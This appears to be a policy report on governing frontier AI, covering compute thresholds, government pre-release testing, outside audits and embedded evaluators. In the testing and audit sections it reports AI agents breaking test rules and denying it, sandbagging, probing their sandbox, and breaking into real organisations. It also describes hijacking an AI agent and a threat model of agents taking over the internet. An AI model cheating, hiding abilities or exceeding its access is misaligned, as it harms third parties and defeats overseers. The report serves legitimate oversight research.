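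They checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Later counts are a better test. The method predicted 45 models above 10^25 by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had found 33 by about the middle of that year, which is roughly on course. It also predicted seven models above 10^26 by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI had numerical estimates for only two at mid-year.

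The counts of models above 10^26 may be too high. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, well short of 4.1. Kumar and Manning expected developers to devote a growing share of their chips to AI work, which could close some of the gap. McCandlish's statement is another reason to doubt the counts, since Anthropic is one of the few companies that could have supplied many of the 17 new models. The forecast also includes Chinese models that their developers may never offer in Europe or the United States, so it may overstate the number that regulators there would have to cover.

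Other errors lower the forecast. It relies on a database of notable models, so it misses obscure ones, and it leaves out companies that take on legal duties by modifying someone else's model. The European threshold will probably cover a few dozen new models a year by 2028, but the forecast range is too wide for a regulator to plan staffing around a single figure.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

A fixed threshold becomes outdated because cheaper computing brings more companies above it, including some whose models are unremarkable, and better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it.

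Critics of SB 1047 sometimes confused cheaper computing with more efficient training. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, a 2024 interview, Midha argued that efficient models would soon match what 10^26 operations could then achieve, and that the threshold would therefore cover many more developers. Cheaper computing does bring more developers under the law, but greater efficiency does the reverse, because a start-up that needs only 10^25 operations to build an equally good model stays outside it.

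The faster algorithms improve, the sooner any compute threshold becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations to reach in October 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold.

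The same estimates show how much time a legislature would gain by lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that now needs 10^26 operations will need 10^25 in about two years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the capability will need 10^25 in seven months, and a bill introduced in December 2026 might not take effect much sooner.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more compute each time it answers. They might let the model reason at greater length, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, gives the example of a task that would require a model trained with 10^26 operations if it had to answer in one pass. A model trained with only 10^24 operations might manage the same task by using more compute on each attempt.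 Ansari finds that the American order and the European Act both attach duties to the compute used to train a model, but not to the compute used to run it.

This gap is serious for a law that counts only training operations, but less so if regulators also monitor data centres. Barnett notes that reaching dangerous ability this way may take so much compute that only large clusters could supply it. Software that lets a model use tools and keep notes between sessions is harder to deal with, because it can add a lot of ability for very little compute.

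Distillation also weakens the threshold. Developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability. Suppose a student has 50 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. By the shortcut given earlier, that takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold. Training the teacher may have taken a hundred times as many operations, but those do not count towards the student's total.

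The EU's rule on artificial data closes part of this gap. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a teacher with 500 billion active parameters would use about 10^24 operations to write one trillion tokens. That would raise the student's total to 4 × 10^24. If the teacher wrote all 10 trillion tokens, the total would reach 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. A developer can avoid most of the added computation by using a small amount of well-chosen data, so the rule catches only the most compute-intensive kind of distillation.

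Spreading training over several sites undermines rules based on cluster size and makes an undeclared run harder to notice. A law that counts operations still applies if the developer declares the run, because the number of operations does not change. Barnett suggests that governments could lower the cluster size that triggers monitoring, limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or look for unusual data traffic between sites. Each measure would bring more ordinary computing under supervision, and a capable adversary might still defeat the traffic monitoring.

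### Comparing the remedies

Legislators could lower the threshold, index it to the largest training run, add a capability test, or regulate the developer as a whole. The table applies these remedies to four hypothetical models, assuming that the largest run to date took 10^27 operations.

| Model | Fixed at 10^26 | Fixed at 10^25 | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Rule based on the developer | Capability test |
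|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient frontier model from a leading company, 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary model from a small firm, 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Frontier model from a rich newcomer with no sales, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the rule looks at capital or spending | Yes |
| Distilled model from a small firm, dangerous in one field, 4 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No | Yes, if somebody tests it |

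**Lowering the threshold** is the simplest change, and it would probably cover some of the models that McCandlish described. It would also cover the small firm's ordinary model, which is Sacks's complaint, unless the law exempts small developers or gives them lighter duties. The threshold would also have to be lowered again later. The EU can revise its figure without passing a new law, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department only raise the threshold, a restriction that made sense to people who worried mainly about cheaper computing. If algorithms are now the larger influence, lowering the threshold would be more useful than raising it, and the department would not have the power to do so.

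**Indexing** the threshold to a tenth of the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. They suggest that a regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time, so that developers know the rule before they start training. But the size of the largest run would have to be public, or at least known to the regulator. A single enormous run could also exempt every other developer's models. If one company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a rival's model at 9 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, although it would be no less dangerous.

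By Sacks's figure for the leading models, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would today be 10^26, the number already in American law. Indexing the threshold this way would solve the problem of rising counts but not McCandlish's problem. It is acceptable if the main worry is unfamiliar abilities that appear first in the largest models, because the threshold would continue to cover those models. It is less suitable if the worry is a fixed ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, because a model with that ability remains dangerous after it falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capability.

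A threshold based on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms, could cover an efficient model that used less raw compute. But no court could enforce it, because the estimates are too uncertain. If algorithms improve somewhere between threefold and sixtyfold a year, two honest analysts could disagree about the same model by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two.

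**Capability tests** measure what legislators care about, and they are the only remedy in the table that reaches the distilled model. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before release for "frontier-defining" models, on the grounds that their abilities may be novel and their risks less understood. This trigger would cover an efficient Claude model that advanced the frontier, regardless of its total training compute. But someone has to test a model before its results can bring it under the law, and testing every model is too expensive. Capability tests therefore work better as a second trigger alongside compute, like the European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP.

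**Regulating the developer** most directly addresses McCandlish's disclosure. Once a company qualifies, its duties can extend to all its advanced models, including small, efficient ones and those it keeps for internal use. The company then gains nothing by keeping a particular model below the compute threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act only partly take this approach, because a company's revenue or spending matters only after it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

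A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows what a broader version might look like. To qualify, a company would have to meet at least one of several criteria, including raising more than $1 billion for AI development, spending more than $500 million a year on AI research, having more than 500 employees working on AI, or carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations. It would also have to develop or control a system that meets a separate capability requirement, which should exclude large banks and retailers. The rich newcomer in the table would qualify through the money it had raised, even before it had sold anything.

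Of the four remedies, this one fits the evidence of 2026 best, provided that the financial tests include capital or spending and that compute remains one way to qualify. It works least well for small outsiders. A firm with thirty employees and a distilled model would fall below every financial and compute threshold, and the regulator would learn that the model was dangerous only if someone examined it. Such a model has to get its ability from a stronger one, so controlling this risk depends heavily on how well developers and governments test the strongest models before release.

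## Testing by government institutes before release

The British and American governments each run an institute that tests the most capable AI models before release. No law requires a developer to take part. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most documents use the name it had until recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

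### Access by agreement

AISI relies on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and could gain that power only through legislation. CAISI works under signed agreements. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated those with its existing partners. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

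Britain and the United States choose models for testing differently. In October 2024 AISI said that it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models, and that training compute was one way to identify them in advance, though it could miss some. The American method dates from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies run a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". An efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could therefore qualify, but one that was dangerous only in biology would not, because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities.

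Outside testers have mostly worked through an external interface, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They send requests to the model from their own computers, much as a customer would, and study the replies. The safeguards on a finished product hinder this testing, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to discuss one. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting around its safeguards. Testers still need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

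The time available for testing also depends on the agreement. The American order provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer releases a covered model to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). AISI has no legal right to any minimum period.

Developers receive feedback on their models. Specialists from across the US government can take part in testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some US testing takes place in classified settings. The public sees only what an institute decides to publish, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

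Voluntary access can disappear quickly, as it did for Britain's AISI in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the 22nd. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) summarises press reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The administration wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration then dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

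A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would have much less power over a model that an American company kept for its own use.

### Two published evaluations

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, on two kinds of task. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

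The second, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from appsecadventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of the institute's report.

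The average is more useful for tracking progress, because the count of completed attacks leaves out an attempt that reaches step 30 and then fails. The three completed attacks matter more for judging danger, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulation "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" is by itself weak evidence of greater capability, since two equally capable models would quite often differ by that much over ten attempts. The "Cooling Tower" result is more informative, because no model had completed that simulation before.

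Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners when it announced the model, before AISI had published anything, so these scores did not cause the restriction. The evaluation gave outsiders independent evidence for a decision that sceptics might otherwise have dismissed as marketing.

An earlier test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf, did lead to changes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. The testers combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The test had no comparison group because it was meant to find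 flaws, not to rank models.

AISI tried to defeat the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it access beyond the ordinary interface, including prototypes of the safeguards and the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to retraining the filters.

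Developers can easily accept findings like these because the testers can demonstrate the flaw, fixing it is usually cheap, and customers benefit. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would cost the developer far more, and neither institute can make a company act on such a finding.

### What a success or a failure proves

The three completed attacks show that Mythos Preview can take over a network like the simulated one, but not that it could take over a well-defended company. The simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, a limitation AISI acknowledged, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

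Testers also have to check how a model reached its answer. In July 2026 AISI found that all five leading models it checked had broken the rules of its hacking tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model that finds a shortcut to the hidden text can get a score that overstates its hacking skill. Since asking the model is unreliable, testers have to read the records of what it did.

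A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than a success. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. If testers make only ten attempts, all ten will fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the testers will report that the model could not do it. To reduce the chance of missing the ability to 5%, they would need 29 attempts, each at a task that takes a person many hours. Better tools or clearer instructions might also raise the success rate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares policies in which companies address this problem by promising tests that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities.

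A negative result also goes out of date quickly. No model was known to have completed "Cooling Tower" when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but a newer version completed it about a month later. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the latest models then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The shorter doubling time raises the implied annual growth from a factor of 2.8 to almost six.

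A model might also hide what it can do. In a 2025 experiment by AISI researchers, one team trained five models, some of them to underperform on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. The second team's best method was to train each suspect model on a single correct example, which brought out the hidden ability but sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform. Testers who can only query a model through an interface cannot use this method, because they cannot train the model.

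A model would have to recognise tests in order to underperform only in them. AISI looked at part of this problem in April 2026, when it ran an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the outside. AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows that a test environment can reveal a great deal about who is running it, but not how often models use such clues to change their behaviour, which is harder to measure.

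When testers find nothing, a regulator needs to know how many attempts they made, what tools they used, which version of the model they tested, and whether they could retrain it.

### Models already in use inside the company

Testing before public release may come weeks after a company's own staff start using the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If the government had received the model 30 days before the announcement, Anthropic's staff would already have had it for at least 12 days.

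Developers have good reasons to work with a model well before release, since they need to find faults and do much of their own safety testing then. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that three kinds of harm can occur before any outside tester sees the model. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse a powerful model, or the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. This last harm could begin during training.

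The timing of tests matters partly because a model can be stolen before release. A developer can withhold a dangerous model from customers after a bad test result, but it cannot recover weights that a foreign intelligence service copied a month earlier.

The 2026 escapes happened during tests, which makes the third danger less hypothetical than it was when METR wrote about it. By October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had warned that risks were emerging earlier, during AI development.

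Maheshwari and colleagues note that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice already require developers to plan for the risks of using models internally. These rules mostly require plans and reports. They do not give a government institute the right to test a model before the company's own engineers start to rely on it.

### Notice and tests during training

Governments could learn about a model earlier if developers had to give the first notice when they plan a training run. The EU already requires notice around the time a developer learns that a model's training will cross 10^25 operations, and the revoked American order also required developers to report their plans. A testing institute could use that notice to prepare specialists and agree on access with the developer before training ends.

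Testing during a training run is harder to arrange. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 29 days for 10^26 operations, so a 30-day government test would take about as long as the training. Leaving the chips idle during the test would cost about $130 million at the rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour used earlier. Any workable scheme therefore has to let training continue while testers examine a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through.

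*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a waiting period for new model checkpoints. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it lets the auditor confirm later that the model in use is the one the developer registered. For a fixed number of days after sending the hash, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The waiting period would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

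Suppose a developer registers a checkpoint on 1 March under a ten-day rule. Its engineers may use that version for ordinary work from 11 March, while training continues. If the developer saves a better version on 15 March, they can't use it for that work until 25 March. The company's staff would always be working with a model at least ten days old. On the cluster above, ten days is about a third of a 10^26 run, so the model in use could be considerably behind the model in training.

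The post argues against also blocking further training, because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. It allows an exception for emergencies, such as using a corrected model to stop another that is already causing damage. The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and only above a minimum level of capability, so that harmless models were exempt.

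The developer would make that judgement first and face a penalty if it was wrong. This is a weak point, because a company under pressure to move fast would have a reason to find its new model only modestly better. Ten days may also be too short to reveal problems that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together, and the post gives this as the reason the period would probably grow. It also cites a much stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research.

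In September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the eventual aim as a "safety case", an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

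A government that received these documents during training would know much more than it learns from a test just before release. But the developer would still have written them, so they would be most valuable if an institute could also choose a checkpoint and run its own tests on it.

### Delay, secrecy and state capacity

Companies object most directly to delay. BGR reports that a May 2026 draft of the American order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, and that some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order set the period at 30 days and kept the arrangement voluntary. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the text expressly says that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. AISI similarly says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

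A 30-day wait is short compared with the time it takes to train and prepare a frontier model, but it matters for computer security. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The wait would therefore remove between a seventh and a quarter of the period in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar for free. The loss is smaller if the government and its partners spend those days repairing important systems, which is one of the order's purposes.

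Whether the American arrangement is voluntary in practice is disputed. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces a CNBC report that the administration asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 and had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, which is accurate about the text of the order. But a month before that report, the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, so a company that received a request had reason to think that refusing could hurt its business.

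This dispute is hard to settle because the American rules are secret. The White House finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covered.

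Governments have legitimate reasons to keep some details of their pre-release tests secret. A developer could train its model on published test questions, and a detailed report on a biological test might help someone who wants to cause harm. Neither reason applies to the list of companies taking part, the length of the tests or the number of models that raised concern. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions rather than on verifiable evidence.

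The American centre is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The computing power for a single training run of 10^25 operations costs more, at $12.5 million. The centre lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired, and the head of its parent agency now runs it on an acting basis. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

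CAISI has addressed the question of capacity by working more closely with industry. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, said in May that the new agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest". The agreements bring in more models, but the centre still needs people to test them, and it depends on the cooperation of developers, who can be slow to help.

AISI has more money, but it has failed to contain models in its own testing, even though it asks developers to contain dangerous ones. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The institute had given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to imitate a real attacker's conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that some of the agents then took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

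AISI published the incident and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause overlapped with the White House's request to withhold new models. When Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 22 September, AISI reportedly had no early access to them, and the pause would have prevented it from running its riskiest cyber tests on them anyway.

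## Outside auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

An auditor can look into an AI company's security and the evidence it gives for calling its models safe. An auditor can also look into whether the company reads the logs of its own AI agents and who decided that a worrying test result was acceptable, neither of which a government institute learns by testing a model.

Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028, so practical experience so far comes from voluntary work. The nonprofit evaluator METR has done much of this work, including repeated reviews of Anthropic's safety reports. METR has in the past avoided calling itself an auditor, but its reviews are the closest published examples of what an audit might involve.

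### Checking the evidence behind a safety claim

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its wider argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

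With only this evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The tests are better evidence than the lack of public reports, which is weak support because a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

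A regulator needs both capability tests and audits of the argument behind a claim. A capability test could not have revealed the miscounted answer. But if METR had only audited the argument, it would have known that the claim was badly supported, but not whether it was true.

An outside review can also make a company search its own records more carefully, even before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three break-ins at other organisations. In August, before METR had analysed anything, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with it and noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company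 then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff. Much of this process depends on the company and its staff answering honestly. A developer that wanted to mislead its reviewers could withhold information, and they might never find out.

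### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers a scale for how far a reader should trust an audit. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI to develop this kind of auditing. The scale has four "AI Assurance Levels", and each demands more access than the one below:

- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems. The auditor can use the models and see some private information, but takes much of what the company says on trust. This is close to the best of existing practice.
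- **Level 2** extends to the organisation that builds the systems. The auditor needs internal documents and interviews with staff to judge how the company makes decisions about safety.
- **Level 3** requires deeper and more continuous access, so that the auditor can check important statements independently.
- **Level 4** is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It would give enough confidence to support a treaty between governments.

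Brundage and colleagues treat level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 need methods that nobody has fully developed yet.

The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could report at level 4 that a developer was dangerously careless. A favourable report at level 1 means only that the auditor found no serious problem in the material it saw, which may have been a small part of the relevant evidence.

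### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment is when a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend.

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. Three ideas do most of the work:

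- The models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do harm without detection.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic had failed to notice was unlikely, judging by its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, and its assessment of the models themselves.
- If a model was misaligned after all, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

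In the worst case, where a model had a severe hidden fault that affected its behaviour everywhere, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they thought this was due mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

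The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they had only one document, they could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not check the logs and test results behind it.

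Limited capability is only temporarily reassuring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive worried in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months (Amodei, 2026). He was imagining agents about as misaligned as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable. If that forecast is even roughly right, METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic could disappear during 2027. Anthropic would then have to rely on the safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found less convincing.

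Sixteen days after the misalignment review, METR published a second review, of the same Risk Report's section on automating AI research. This time the reviewers had extensive non-public data as well as a private version of the report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

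A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

A review of a finished report comes late. METR gave its opinion in October on Anthropic's models as they stood in July, and by then the company had released newer ones. An embedded evaluator is meant to shorten that delay by working inside the developer continuously, with access similar to an employee's.

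Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators in September 2026 and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei also sees them as the way to verify any later promise to slow development.

Within weeks, Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices and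 have access similar to that of its own risk assessors. By the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for federal legislation.

This is far more access than METR had for its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also query the model for ten business days. An evaluator based at the company can ask for a file that nobody offered, and can check a month later whether anything has changed.

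Six evaluators still could not read everything. When Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts, the first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. If each evaluator read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year, the six would need almost 13 years to finish. Anthropic used Claude for this review. Embedded evaluators will have to rely on similar tools, so they should spend much of their time testing whether the tools miss things. In March 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

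Evaluators may be as short of expertise as they are of time. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warning that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She also warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what the software around it adds.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison holds for access, since both are outsiders who can see the institution's work as it happens, without waiting for a report.

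The comparison with bank supervisors does not hold for authority, because they work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, while METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

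Gyges, writing in mid-September before the METR team had started work, goes too far in treating the arrangement as worthless. METR's reviews have already produced criticism that Anthropic would not have received from a compliant evaluator. But the objection about authority is correct. A bank supervisor who finds a serious problem can take it to an agency with the power to act, whereas METR can tell Anthropic and then the public. A law could give embedded evaluators a right of entry and someone to report to, which would make them much more like bank supervisors.

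Anthropic has set a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

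The Accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. It gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. (Stan names Musk's company as SpaceX.)

| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
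| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts, with each group reviewing another's work. Under the Accord, an outside auditor should find out whether the controls work, which is more than the Illinois law requires. That law mainly requires a check that the company has followed its own framework. The Accord's controls also cover training, so the auditor does not have to wait for a finished model.

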